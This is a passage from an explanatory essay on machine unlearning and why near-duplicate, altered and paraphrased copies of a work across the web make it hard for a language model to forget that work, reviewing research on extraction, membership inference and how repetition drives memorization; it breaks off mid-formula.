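# Why near-duplicate copies across the web make it hard for an AI model to forget a specific work

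## What would it mean for a model to forget one work?

Machine unlearning is a branch of computer science concerned with removing the effect of chosen training data from an AI model. It began with privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and researchers wondered how a company could comply after training a model on that data. Copyright has since become another motive, as a newspaper, novelist or illustrator may want a particular work removed from a model. A work here means whatever the person wants removed, such as an article, book or picture, including every copy of it. Much of the difficulty comes from these copies, because a popular work appears in many places on the web, often in slightly different forms, and a model trained on web data may learn from all of them.

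### How a model learns, and what stays behind

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Software first splits text into tokens, each often a word or part of one. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a Jane Austen passage that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few", and so on to the end of the passage. When the model then trains on another book, with a sentence that begins "There are few sights sadder", the same weights shift again.

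Many image models are diffusion models, which are trained differently. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The trained model can then produce a new picture from a caption by starting with pure noise and removing the noise it predicts.

Every passage or picture a model trains on adjusts the same shared weights, so the model has no separate record of each work. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an operator can find one record and delete it. A company can delete a work from its stored training data, but that doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

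AI companies have gone further and concluded that the work is not in the model at all. Google told the Copyright Office that a model holds no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as long strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, reply that a statistical pattern can be as loose as the tendency of "time" to follow "once upon a", or so specific that the pattern is the text. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test in which researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" one word at a time. After "Colorless", the model put the probability of "green" at 20%, and it gave every later word more than 90%. Ordinary English offers no reason to expect "sleep" after "ideas", so those probabilities come from Chomsky's sentence.

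Under the definition Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote for lawyers, a model has memorized a specific piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Researchers measure memorization in two main ways.

One is extraction, which means getting the model to output training material verbatim or nearly so. The usual test is to give the model the start of a passage, often 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the next 50. A success is rarely luck, because the model has to get every token right. Even if it had a 90% chance of producing each correct token, it would complete the passage only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured such probabilities for 200 books and 14 models whose weights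 anyone can download. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models of 2025 also reproduced long stretches of the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word.

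The other measure is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. In the strongest versions, the tester trains many reference models, some with the item and some without, records how well each group predicts it, and checks which group the model in question resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 small language models to test the limits of this method. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their attack stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Its success showed no correlation with extraction, so the two measures seem to detect different effects of training.

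A negative result on either test is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the work. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model can encode a passage even if no prompt reliably reproduces it.

### What unlearning methods remove

Unlearning research starts from a list of training items to remove. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls this list the forget set, D_f, and the full training data D. The remaining data is the retain set, D_r = D \ D_f. Running a training procedure A on all the data produced the original model, M_o = A(D).

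Exact unlearning discards M_o and trains a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, M_r = A(D_r), or does something equivalent. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes one equivalent method, which splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their answers. Deleting an item then requires retraining only the model whose part contained it. Approximate unlearning keeps M_o and adjusts its weights until it behaves as M_r would. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. The formal goal is therefore that the distribution of models produced by unlearning should be indistinguishable from the distribution produced by retraining.

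All of this depends on D_f, which contains training examples, while the person who complains has a work in mind. Even a single copy of a work may not correspond to a single training example, since developers may cut a long text into pieces and spread them over several examples, as Cooper and Grimmelmann note. The mismatch is much larger when there are many copies.

### One article on 40 pages

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a 900-word investigation into a footbridge that was closed for six years because the council had lost an inspection report. The story is popular, and by the time an AI developer collects its training data, 40 web pages contain some version of it.

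| Kind of copy | What the page holds | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The newspaper's own page | 1 |
| Mirror | The same page, unaltered, at another address, such as an archive | 6 |
| Repost | The full text on somebody else's site, under a new headline and among other menus and advertisements | 9 |
| Excerpt | A paragraph or two inside a different text | 8 |
| Fuzzy duplicate | The text with some tokens replaced, inserted, dropped or out of order, as in a scan full of misread letters | 5 |
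| Paraphrase | A retelling that keeps the meaning and changes most of the wording | 7 |
| Translation | The article in another language | 2 |
| Crop | The photograph alone, cut down to the padlock | 2 |

The mirrors are exact duplicates, identical to the original token for token. Near-duplicate is the umbrella term for any copy that differs from the original but recognizably derives from it, and it covers most of the rest of the table. (A repost can go either way: the article's text may be identical even though the page around it is not.)

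The newspaper asks the developer to remove the article, giving the address of its own page. The developer puts that page in the forget set and retrains from scratch, which is exact unlearning by the definition above. But the other 39 pages were in the retain set. Unless deduplication, the removal of repeated material before training, caught some of them, the new model has still been trained on fifteen full copies of the article and five with small changes. Splitting the data into parts does not help either, because the other copies are scattered across parts that the developer does not retrain.

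This also happens in real datasets. *LoTUS* (2025), a paper on unlearning for image models, reports that some pictures in MUFAC, a dataset used to test unlearning methods, appeared in both the forget set and the retain set under different filenames. A method could handle both sets correctly and still leave the model with those pictures. For text, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) that models retrained without certain sequences could still complete about 40% of them, partly because of near-duplicates.

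A longer list of texts to unlearn would help, but a newspaper would struggle to write one. Liu points out that the *New York Times* could ask a developer to unlearn its articles but could not list every quotation and reworking of them.

### Four meanings of "forgotten"

When the developer writes back that the model has forgotten the footbridge article, it could mean any of four things.

Forgetting a work could mean that the listed file is gone from the training data. This definition concerns what is stored, and it is easy to meet, but it can still be useful. Bogen and colleagues observe that if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data and retraining may be enough, whatever the new model can still output.

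Forgetting a work could mean that every copy is gone from the data, which requires deciding what counts as a copy. Under a rule from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, a passage s is a member of the training data if the data contain any passage y of the same length with d(y, s) ≤ ε, where d measures how much two passages differ and ε is an adjustable limit. At ε = 0, only verbatim text counts. A higher limit includes the fuzzy duplicates, which the researchers regard as members for practical purposes because the model has seen the content. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues use a different rule, under which a passage is a member if it shares even one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with anything in the data. A small n catches more copies but also more text that isn't a copy. Neither rule works well for the translations, which share almost no tokens with the original. The seven paraphrases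 are other people's articles, so a developer who deletes them to satisfy one newspaper also removes the work of seven other writers.

A stronger claim is that the model is as it would be had it never seen the work. Exact unlearning guarantees this only for the items in the forget set, which may not include every copy of the work. Bogen and colleagues examine a courtroom argument in which a company retrains its model without the plaintiff's work, shows that the output still resembles it, and concludes that the work was never the cause. The conclusion fails if other copies or derivatives stayed in the data. "Never seen the work" can also mean two different things. It might describe a model trained on none of the 40 pages, which a developer could in principle build. It might instead describe a model from a world in which the newspaper never ran the story, the council faced no embarrassment,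 and no later coverage mentioned any, but nobody can assemble the training data for such a model.

Finally, the developer may mean only that the model no longer outputs the work. A filter that checks answers before users see them can achieve this without changing the weights. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a July 2025 meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, reports that most developers were taking this approach, while exact and approximate unlearning remained mainly research topics. Users can sometimes get around a filter with a clever prompt. The filter also has to recognize the article to block it, so the wider system keeps some record of the text. Output alone cannot show what a model has memorized, because even a model that was not trained on the article will print it in full for a user who pastes it in and asks for it back.

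### Wording and facts

Any of these claims can concern the article's wording or what it reports. Copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a newspaper with a copyright complaint wants the wording gone. It has no claim against a model that can still explain, in different words, why the footbridge was shut. A council clerk whom the article blames by name may want the model to stop repeating the accusation, even in paraphrase. Gray and Smith conclude that a check has to fit the goal, since a test for verbatim output is right for the newspaper but nearly useless for the clerk.

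Facts are also harder to list than sentences, because a fact may not appear in any one document. In Gray and Smith's example, one text mentions that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another that John's house is in Washington, and a model can combine the two. Similarly, a model might reconstruct the footbridge story from council minutes and a contractor's notice, even after all 40 pages were deleted.

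Some researchers therefore consider it correct for a model to retain facts that other documents share. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, uses documents that each mix facts found in several documents with content found in only one. After a request to forget one document, the model should lose what was unique to it and keep whatever the remaining documents support. This standard makes sense for a newspaper that objects to the copying of its prose. But it leaves very few facts to forget from a widely retold article, because the paraphrases repeat nearly everything the article reported.

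The line between wording and content is less clear for fiction and pictures. A novel's plot survives in reviews and summaries much as the footbridge facts do, but a drawn character is itself protected expression, and a model can learn it from pictures that don't copy any particular drawing. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World, and the model produces a recognizable Mickey Mouse on request.

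## How much more does a model memorize a text it sees many times?

Exact copies are the simplest kind to study. In the footbridge example, a model could see the same 900 words 16 times, from the original page, six mirrors and nine reposts. Researchers agree that such repetition increases memorization. They have found different patterns in how memorization rises with the number of copies, partly because they measure different things, and they dispute whether a model can ever memorize a text from a single copy.

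### Counting copies in existing models

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the first broad measurements in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of four language models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. Its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often a passage occurs there and check whether the models reproduce it.

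Very few passages occur hundreds of times, so a purely random sample would have been little use. The researchers instead sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies (6 to 8, for example, or 724 to 861) and drew 1,000 of each length from each band, for a total of roughly 500,000 passages of 50 to 500 tokens. The model received all of a passage except its last 50 tokens and continued it, always choosing the most probable next token. A passage counted as extractable only if all 50 tokens matched the original.

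The share of extractable passages grew with the logarithm of the number of copies:

share extractable ≈ a + b · log₁₀(copies)

Here b is the percentage points gained each time the number of copies grows tenfold, and both a and b depend on the model and the prompt. Going from 9 copies to 90 therefore adds about as much as going from 90 to 900, although the second step takes ten times as many extra copies.

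Memorization grew in the same way with model size and prompt length. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model completed 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. To check that the models weren't just good at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

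These percentages come from a sample chosen to contain a lot of repeated text, and they vary a lot with how the test is run. With a 150-token prompt, the 2.7-billion-weight model reproduced 53.6% of passages that had 100 copies. In another experiment in the same paper, the figure for 100 copies was 15.8%, or 32.6% when continuations that matched text elsewhere in the training data were also counted.

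The rule also held less well outside GPT-Neo. In T5, a family of models that learn by filling in randomly deleted tokens, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to reproduce than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because the passages in the first group were mostly blank space. OPT, a family trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, showed similar but far weaker trends. Even an OPT model with 66 billion weights had memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether OPT memorized less because its training data was cleaner or simply because it was different. The logarithm therefore describes an average trend, and the value of b for one model can't be applied to another.

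Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) tested models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They had the models generate text without a prompt from the training data and counted how often each 100-character stretch of that data appeared in the output. On average, a stretch with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a stretch with one.

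If the rate follows a power law, with rate ∝ copiesᵅ, then α is about 3 over that range, since 10³ = 1,000. If a model repeated its training text in proportion to how often it occurs, α would be 1. Every model Kandpal and colleagues tested had a steeper curve than that, although they had thought a roughly proportional relationship would be natural, and they left the reason open. The absolute rates were low throughout, and the models almost never generated stretches that had only one copy in the training data.

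The two results are compatible, even though one team's curve flattens as copies accumulate and the other's steepens. The completion test of Carlini and colleagues is pass or fail, so more copies cannot improve the result for a passage that already passes. Free generation depends on the probability of the whole passage, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a small increase for each token can make a long passage much more likely. For example, raising each token's probability from 0.80 to 0.92 makes a 50-token passage about 1,000 times more likely (1.15⁵⁰ ≈ 1,080). Modest gains on each token could therefore produce the steep curve, though no experiment has confirmed this as the cause.

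Both curves suggest that a newspaper gains little by getting one page deleted. Suppose they applied directly to the footbridge article, with 16 full copies reduced to 15. The logarithmic rule predicts a drop of b · log₁₀(16/15), which is less than 3% of the drop from a tenfold cut. With an α of 3, the model would generate the article's passages about 18% less often.

### Planting passages on purpose

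Counting copies in existing data doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Passages that occur hundreds of times on the web are often formulaic, such as software licences and cookie notices, so a model might reproduce them partly because they are easy to predict. Researchers can measure the effect better by planting ordinary passages in the training data and choosing at random how many times each one appears.

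Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted texts in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The texts included book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies and test questions, and each was planted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The researchers first removed documents that matched any planted text, so that the counts would be right. They used two training corpora, one of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion, and planted the same texts in both. The planted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. For comparison, they trained matching models on both corpora without the planted texts.

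More copies again meant more memorization, and the 8-billion-weight model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. At the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens had memorized less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus.

The Hubble paper recommends dilution, which means training on a larger corpus, to reduce the risk from sensitive text. This may well work for a password that leaked onto one page, but it is less reassuring for a popular work. The experiment held the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew, but a developer who collects five times as much of the web will usually collect more copies of a famous novel too. Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the largest Hubble models, and one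 of them still memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

The *Hubble* experiments also varied when the copies appeared. Six more 1-billion-weight models saw the planted texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them, although versions saved during training showed that it had memorized the texts and then lost them once the copies stopped. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the finished model had memorized more than a model that saw the same copies spread across all of training.

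A developer could use this by placing sensitive material early in training, as Wei and colleagues suggest, but only if they know where it is. In an ordinary shuffled corpus, copies of a popular article appear throughout training, including near the end.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the model trains, even when the number and timing of copies are fixed. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared two models with 3 billion weights each. One learned in the usual way, predicting each token from the tokens before it. For the other, the training program cut many documents at two random points and moved the middle part to the end, so that the model learned to predict it from the text on both sides. Developers often use this method, called fill-in-the-middle, for models that complete computer code.

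Both models trained on about 103 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with excerpts from old books mixed in. Each excerpt was 4,096 tokens long and appeared between 1 and 128 times, with 2,810 excerpts at each of twelve repetition counts. The researchers balanced the groups so that their excerpts were similarly predictable to a model trained only on the web pages. They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 exactly. A passage counted as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.

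By this measure, the conventional model had memorized 3,279 of the roughly 337,000 passages tested, and the fill-in-the-middle model had memorized 2,230. The conventional model's curve flattened as the number of copies grew, much like the logarithmic rule. The fill-in-the-middle model's curve started lower but rose in roughly a straight line, and it was higher at 128 copies. When the target passages were longer, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to overtake the conventional one.

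von Arx and Dieudonné suggest an explanation. Conventional training presents every copy in the same order, which builds up a few long, confident continuations. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts each copy in a different place, so the model learns to recover many shorter pieces. Their data stop at 128 copies, so nobody knows how far the straight line continues. It does show that the flattening curve is no law of language models in general, even when every copy of the source text is identical.

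The overall rates in this experiment were low, at about 1% of passages or less, partly because of where in the excerpts the test started. Both models did much better at continuing an excerpt from its beginning than from a random point inside it, so an estimate of how much of a book a model has memorized depends on which passages the tester picks.

### Is one copy ever enough?

If a model could memorize a passage from a single exposure, removing every copy but one would achieve little. Some passages do seem to be memorized after very few exposures. Carlini and colleagues found text that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced exactly, although it occurred only a couple of times in the Pile. They also found text that occurred thousands of times and that the model did not reproduce exactly.

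Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that the single-exposure cases are mostly an illusion. They looked at passages memorized by Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. For the version with 6.9 billion weights, 94% of the memorized passages occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. The researchers read through the remaining 6% by hand and sorted them into four groups:

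| Kind of passage | Share of the rare cases | Why the model can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies exist with different spacing, punctuation or wording, so an exact search misses them |
| Induction | 17% | The text follows a pattern, such as a numbered sequence |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns in a way the prompt makes clear |

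In some of these cases, a version of the model saved before the passage appeared in training could already write it. In others, the count had missed copies of the passage. A text that an exact search finds only once may therefore have near-duplicates throughout the training data.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well models recall a passage they have seen once. They took partly trained Pythia models, inserted one new passage into a single batch of training examples, and continued training for 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the insertion. At the peak, the model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce an average of 12 consecutive tokens, which is less than half a sentence. When the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens into nonsense, the model could reproduce about 5. Recall was worse with larger batches. The 12-token result came from batches of 128 examples, while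 Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The researchers conclude that a model of this size is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (2025), Duan, Khona and colleagues followed passages that occurred once, early in the training of two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. To exclude trivial text, they kept only passages that a compression program could shrink by less than a fifth. They gave each model 32 tokens and counted the single-token edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the true ones.

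The model never learned most of these passages. For the few it did reproduce, the edit count fluctuated from one saved version to the next, without the steady trend that gradual forgetting would produce. The model did not reproduce some passages after 10,000 training steps but did by 19,000, although it had not been trained on them again in between. The researchers call these memories latent.

They then tried to make the model produce latent passages early. They took the model at step 10,000, added a small amount of random noise to every weight, and repeated this 200 times with different noise. The best of the 200 altered models came close to reproducing passages that the unaltered model would produce only later in training. The same method did not recover passages that the model never memorized or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 answers from the unaltered model didn't work reliably either,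 so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the result.

This is good evidence that text can be present in the weights even when an ordinary completion test doesn't detect it. It is weaker evidence that a single exposure put the text there. Duan and colleagues reran their analysis of how memories change over time after excluding every passage that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example, but a copy with a small change every 20 tokens would pass that filter. And because they defined latent passages as those the model reproduced at some point, their selection would tend to include templates.

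Their two printed examples are an automatic reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system and a disclaimer from a blog. Both kinds of text exist in many slightly different forms. In the Ubuntu example, later versions of the model added an instruction for joining the Spanish-language channel that the true passage doesn't contain. The model presumably learned it from other forms of the same reply. Huang and colleagues would call this a template or a variation. Checking whether the model could already write such passages before it was first trained on them would help settle this.

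A single exposure can still affect a model even if the model can't recall the text verbatim. In *Hubble*, planting a test question once improved the models' accuracy on that question in three of the test sets. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that simple passages are easier to memorize from few exposures, while complex ones mostly need repetition. The paper used a geometric measure of how complex a passage is to the model.

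In *Position*, which reviews this research, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) side with Huang and colleagues. They write that apparent cases of memorization after a single exposure are often reconstructions of templates or common patterns. That seems right for ordinary prose and for models of the sizes tested. It is less clear for the largest commercial models, because larger models needed fewer copies in every experiment that varied model size. The dispute is about texts seen once, so it doesn't affect the footbridge article, which has 16 full copies.

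### Why repetition works

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a passage, this is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. If w stands for the weights, L for the loss on a batch of examples and η for a small step size, the simplest form of the update is:

w_new = w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the text in the batch a little more probable. Each exact copy of a passage pushes the weights towards the same continuation. But each copy shares its update with the hundreds or thousands of other examples in its batch, which fits the finding that larger batches weaken recall of text seen only once.

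A model learns less from later copies of a text than from earlier ones because the gradient shrinks as its predictions improve. The gradient on the correct token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient's size is 0.80 when p is 0.20 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. This shrinkage fits the flattening curve, but it doesn't explain why the curve is logarithmic in particular.

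The model trains on millions of other texts between one copy and the next, and those updates can undo part of what it learned. This explains dilution, because a larger corpus puts more texts between copies. It also explains why some models lost the planted texts after the first quarter of training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) looked for this effect in Pythia's training. For heavily repeated passages, updates from other data tended to push more strongly against what the model had learned, as did weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all the weights slightly. The paper takes this as a sign that repeated exposure helps keep a passage from being forgotten.

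Kandpal and colleagues also found that when a model trained for twice as many passes over its whole dataset, it generated passages from that dataset about three times as often, however many copies each had. With an α of 3, doubling the copies of only one passage would make the model generate it about eight times as often (2³ = 8). An extra pass also repeats the competing texts, which may be why it has less effect.

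Other parts of the explanation are conjecture. Duan and colleagues propose that, for some passages, later training acts like random noise around a stable memory and does not erode it. This is hard to reconcile with the forgetting seen in *Hubble*, unless the models still retained some of the text they seemed to forget. Wei and colleagues describe their tests in *Hubble* as lower bounds on what the models had memorized.

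How much a model memorizes also depends on its general ability with language. Huang and colleagues found that later versions of the same model memorize longer passages from the same number of copies, probably because a model that already predicts English well has less left to learn. For example, a model needs to have memorized the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book to follow "perfectly normal" with "thank", but almost any model would then predict "you".

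Biderman and colleagues report that models seem to absorb text most readily when they are 10 to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. No theory yet combines capacity, language ability and competition from other data. Researchers can predict that a model is more likely to memorize a passage with 100 copies than one with 10, but they cannot reliably predict which particular passages a large model will memorize.

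## Do altered and reworded copies strengthen memory of the original?

Exact copies make up fewer than half of the 40 pages in the footbridge example. Another five are fuzzy duplicates, which have small changes to the text, and seven are paraphrases. Experiments suggest that a model learns about the original from these pages too, so deleting only the exact copies may not make it forget the work. A copy with a tenth of its tokens changed has more than half the effect of an exact copy. A paraphrase helps a model recall the original wording much less, but it can teach the facts about as well.

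### What one altered copy is worth

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of altered copies with canaries, artificial passages that researchers plant in training data to study memorization. They used the language model Llama 2 to write 200 canaries of 100 tokens each. They planted a random half in the training data and kept the other half out for comparison.

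The researchers planted each canary in its own public-domain book, ten times at random places. One copy was always exact, and they altered the other nine, for example by replacing ten of the 100 tokens in each. They then trained an existing model further on one pass through the 100 books and tested it on the original canaries.

The test was a form of membership inference. For each canary, the researchers divided the model's loss by Llama 2's loss on the same text, which corrects for passages that are easy for any model to predict. A planted canary should have a lower ratio than an unplanted one. The score is the probability that this holds for a random pair of one planted and one unplanted canary, so guessing again scores 0.5.

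The score depends on the model and on how it was trained, so it can't show by itself what an altered copy is worth. The researchers therefore repeated the training with exact copies only, planting one copy of each canary, then two, and so on up to ten. This gave them a curve of test scores for exact copies, and they looked for the point on it that matched the score for the altered copies. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, one exact copy and nine copies with ten replaced tokens scored the same as 6.36 exact copies. (The fraction comes from interpolating between six copies and seven.)

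The exact duplicate equivalent, ρ, is the share of an exact copy's effect that one altered copy has:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of copies planted and ν is the matching number of exact copies. Subtracting 1 from each leaves out the exact copy that was always present. In this run, ρ = (6.36 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.60, and the average over five runs was 0.65. A ρ of 1 would mean that an altered copy is as good as an exact one, and a ρ of 0 would mean that it has no effect.

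This measure, ρ, is more stable than the raw score. With ten exact copies of each canary, the test scored only 0.61 on the smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million weights) but was nearly perfect on the 2.7-billion-weight model. Yet ρ was similar for the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-weight models and only slightly higher for the smallest one. It also barely changed with other membership tests or learning rates.

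### Replaced tokens, noise and shuffling

Shilov and colleagues tested four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion weights, each from a different developer. With 10% of the tokens replaced, one altered copy had as much effect as 0.60 to 0.65 exact copies (ρ), so two altered copies had more effect than one exact copy. With half of the tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.13 and 0.19.

Replacing a tenth of a copy's tokens removes more than a third of its effect on memory of the original, probably because each change also alters the context for the tokens after it. If ten of 100 tokens change at random, only about 65% of the runs of four consecutive tokens stay unchanged.

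It made little difference whether the changes fell in the same places in all nine copies or in different places in each, so copies with different changes can reinforce the model's memory of the same original. The researchers call this mosaic memory because the model seems to assemble a passage from overlapping pieces.

Noise between the pieces reduced memorization surprisingly little. When Shilov and colleagues cut a canary into 20-token pieces and put one random token between them, ρ was 0.83. With ten random tokens in each gap, it was 0.70. Scattering the pieces separately through the training data gave 0.48, so the model must have learned some of the links between pieces across the noise. A web page that breaks up an article with advertisements may therefore still teach the model much of the continuous text. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the model learns to give the noise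 little weight through attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one.

Changing the order of tokens weakened the effect more. Shuffling pieces of a canary until 10% of its token pairs were in the wrong order cut ρ to about 0.53. But when the researchers shuffled ten-token pieces until half of the pairs were in the wrong order, ρ was still 0.44, higher than the 0.31 for the same pieces scattered through the data.

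Cutting tokens from the beginning or end of a canary weakened memorization less than removing the same number from throughout it, because a long stretch stayed intact. Similarly, a blog that quotes one paragraph of the footbridge article still contains an exact copy of that paragraph, even though it omits the rest.

To check that these results apply to real text, the researchers planted passages and near-duplicates from SlimPajama, a public training corpus in which near-duplicates remain common despite deduplication. They counted the edits (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) needed to turn each copy into the original. ρ was 0.71 for copies 1 to 10 edits away, 0.67 at 21 to 30 edits and 0.32 at 41 to 50.

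The middle figure is well above the 0.40 for artificial copies with 25 replaced tokens. This may be because real edits tend to cluster and leave longer stretches untouched, as when a website changes only the names in a standard paragraph. But only 50 passages had enough near-duplicates for this experiment.

Membership inference can detect faint traces of a text, so a high ρ does not guarantee that a model will reproduce the passage. Shilov and colleagues also ran a completion test with 50-token prompts. They scored how closely each continuation matched the true one with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of words. These are the averages for GPT-Neo 2.7B:

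| Copies planted | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 exact | 0.06 |
| 1 exact, 9 with half of the tokens replaced | 0.07 |
| 1 exact, 9 with a tenth of the tokens replaced | 0.17 |
| 10 exact | 0.31 |

Nine lightly altered copies produced a little under half of the improvement that nine exact copies did. Nine heavily altered copies produced almost none, although the membership test could detect their effect. Even with ten exact copies, the model completed only five of the 100 canaries perfectly.

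### Wording or meaning?

An altered copy might strengthen a model's memory of the original by repeating its tokens or its meaning. Shilov and colleagues argue that the tokens matter much more.

Part of the researchers' evidence comes from varying the replacement tokens. In the main experiments, a second language model suggested ten likely tokens for each gap, and the researchers picked one at random, so "The bridge closed in March" might become "The bridge closed in April". In a comparison, they used random tokens instead, which might give "The bridge closed in gravel". With ten tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 for the plausible replacements and 0.54 for the random ones. With fifteen plausible replacements, ρ was 0.52, slightly lower than with ten random ones.

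This is a weak test of meaning, though. "April" fits the sentence but gets the date wrong, so the experiment may measure fluency more than meaning.

The paraphrase experiment is a better test. The researchers used three language models to reword each canary in nine ways, and planted the paraphrases alongside one exact copy. The table compares these paraphrases with copies in which random tokens replaced some of the original tokens. It shows each kind of copy's average overlap with the canary in single tokens and 4-grams, where 100 is complete overlap. All results are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

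| Altered copy | Shared tokens | Shared 4-grams | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random replacements | 98 | 80 | 0.73 |
| 10 random replacements | 95 | 65 | 0.54 |
| 15 random replacements | 93 | 53 | 0.43 |
| 20 random replacements | 90 | 42 | 0.34 |
| 25 random replacements | 88 | 33 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |

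A copy with 15 random words in it makes little sense, but it strengthened memorization of the original more than any of the paraphrases did. Among the paraphrases, memorization rose with the amount of wording shared with the original. The researchers conclude that paraphrases strengthen memorization mostly through the original wording they happen to keep.

The table also suggests that overlap is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared fewer tokens and 4-grams with the canary than the copies with 25 random replacements did, yet they had a higher ρ. Meaning may account for the difference. Random words may also do extra harm to memorization, or a few nearly exact paraphrases may have raised the average, since overlap varied widely among the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues accept that some memorization through meaning may occur.

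Another result supports the importance of wording. When Shilov and colleagues used nearly nonsensical canaries, which had hardly any meaning to preserve, ρ fell with each replacement in the same way as for ordinary text.

The *Hubble* experiments tested wording more directly. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, added one randomly chosen sentence from each pair to the training data, and checked which of the two the model rated as more probable. Models began to favor the added sentence after as few as four copies. A model that had learned only the meaning would not be expected to favor either one.

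Shilov and colleagues caution that they used small models and introduced the canaries only after the models' original training. A larger model trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, offer some evidence that it would. They compared the gradients that a text and its altered versions produce. If g₁ is the gradient for the original and g₂ the gradient for an altered copy, one small training step on the copy changes the loss on the original by approximately:

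change in loss ≈ −η g₁ · g₂

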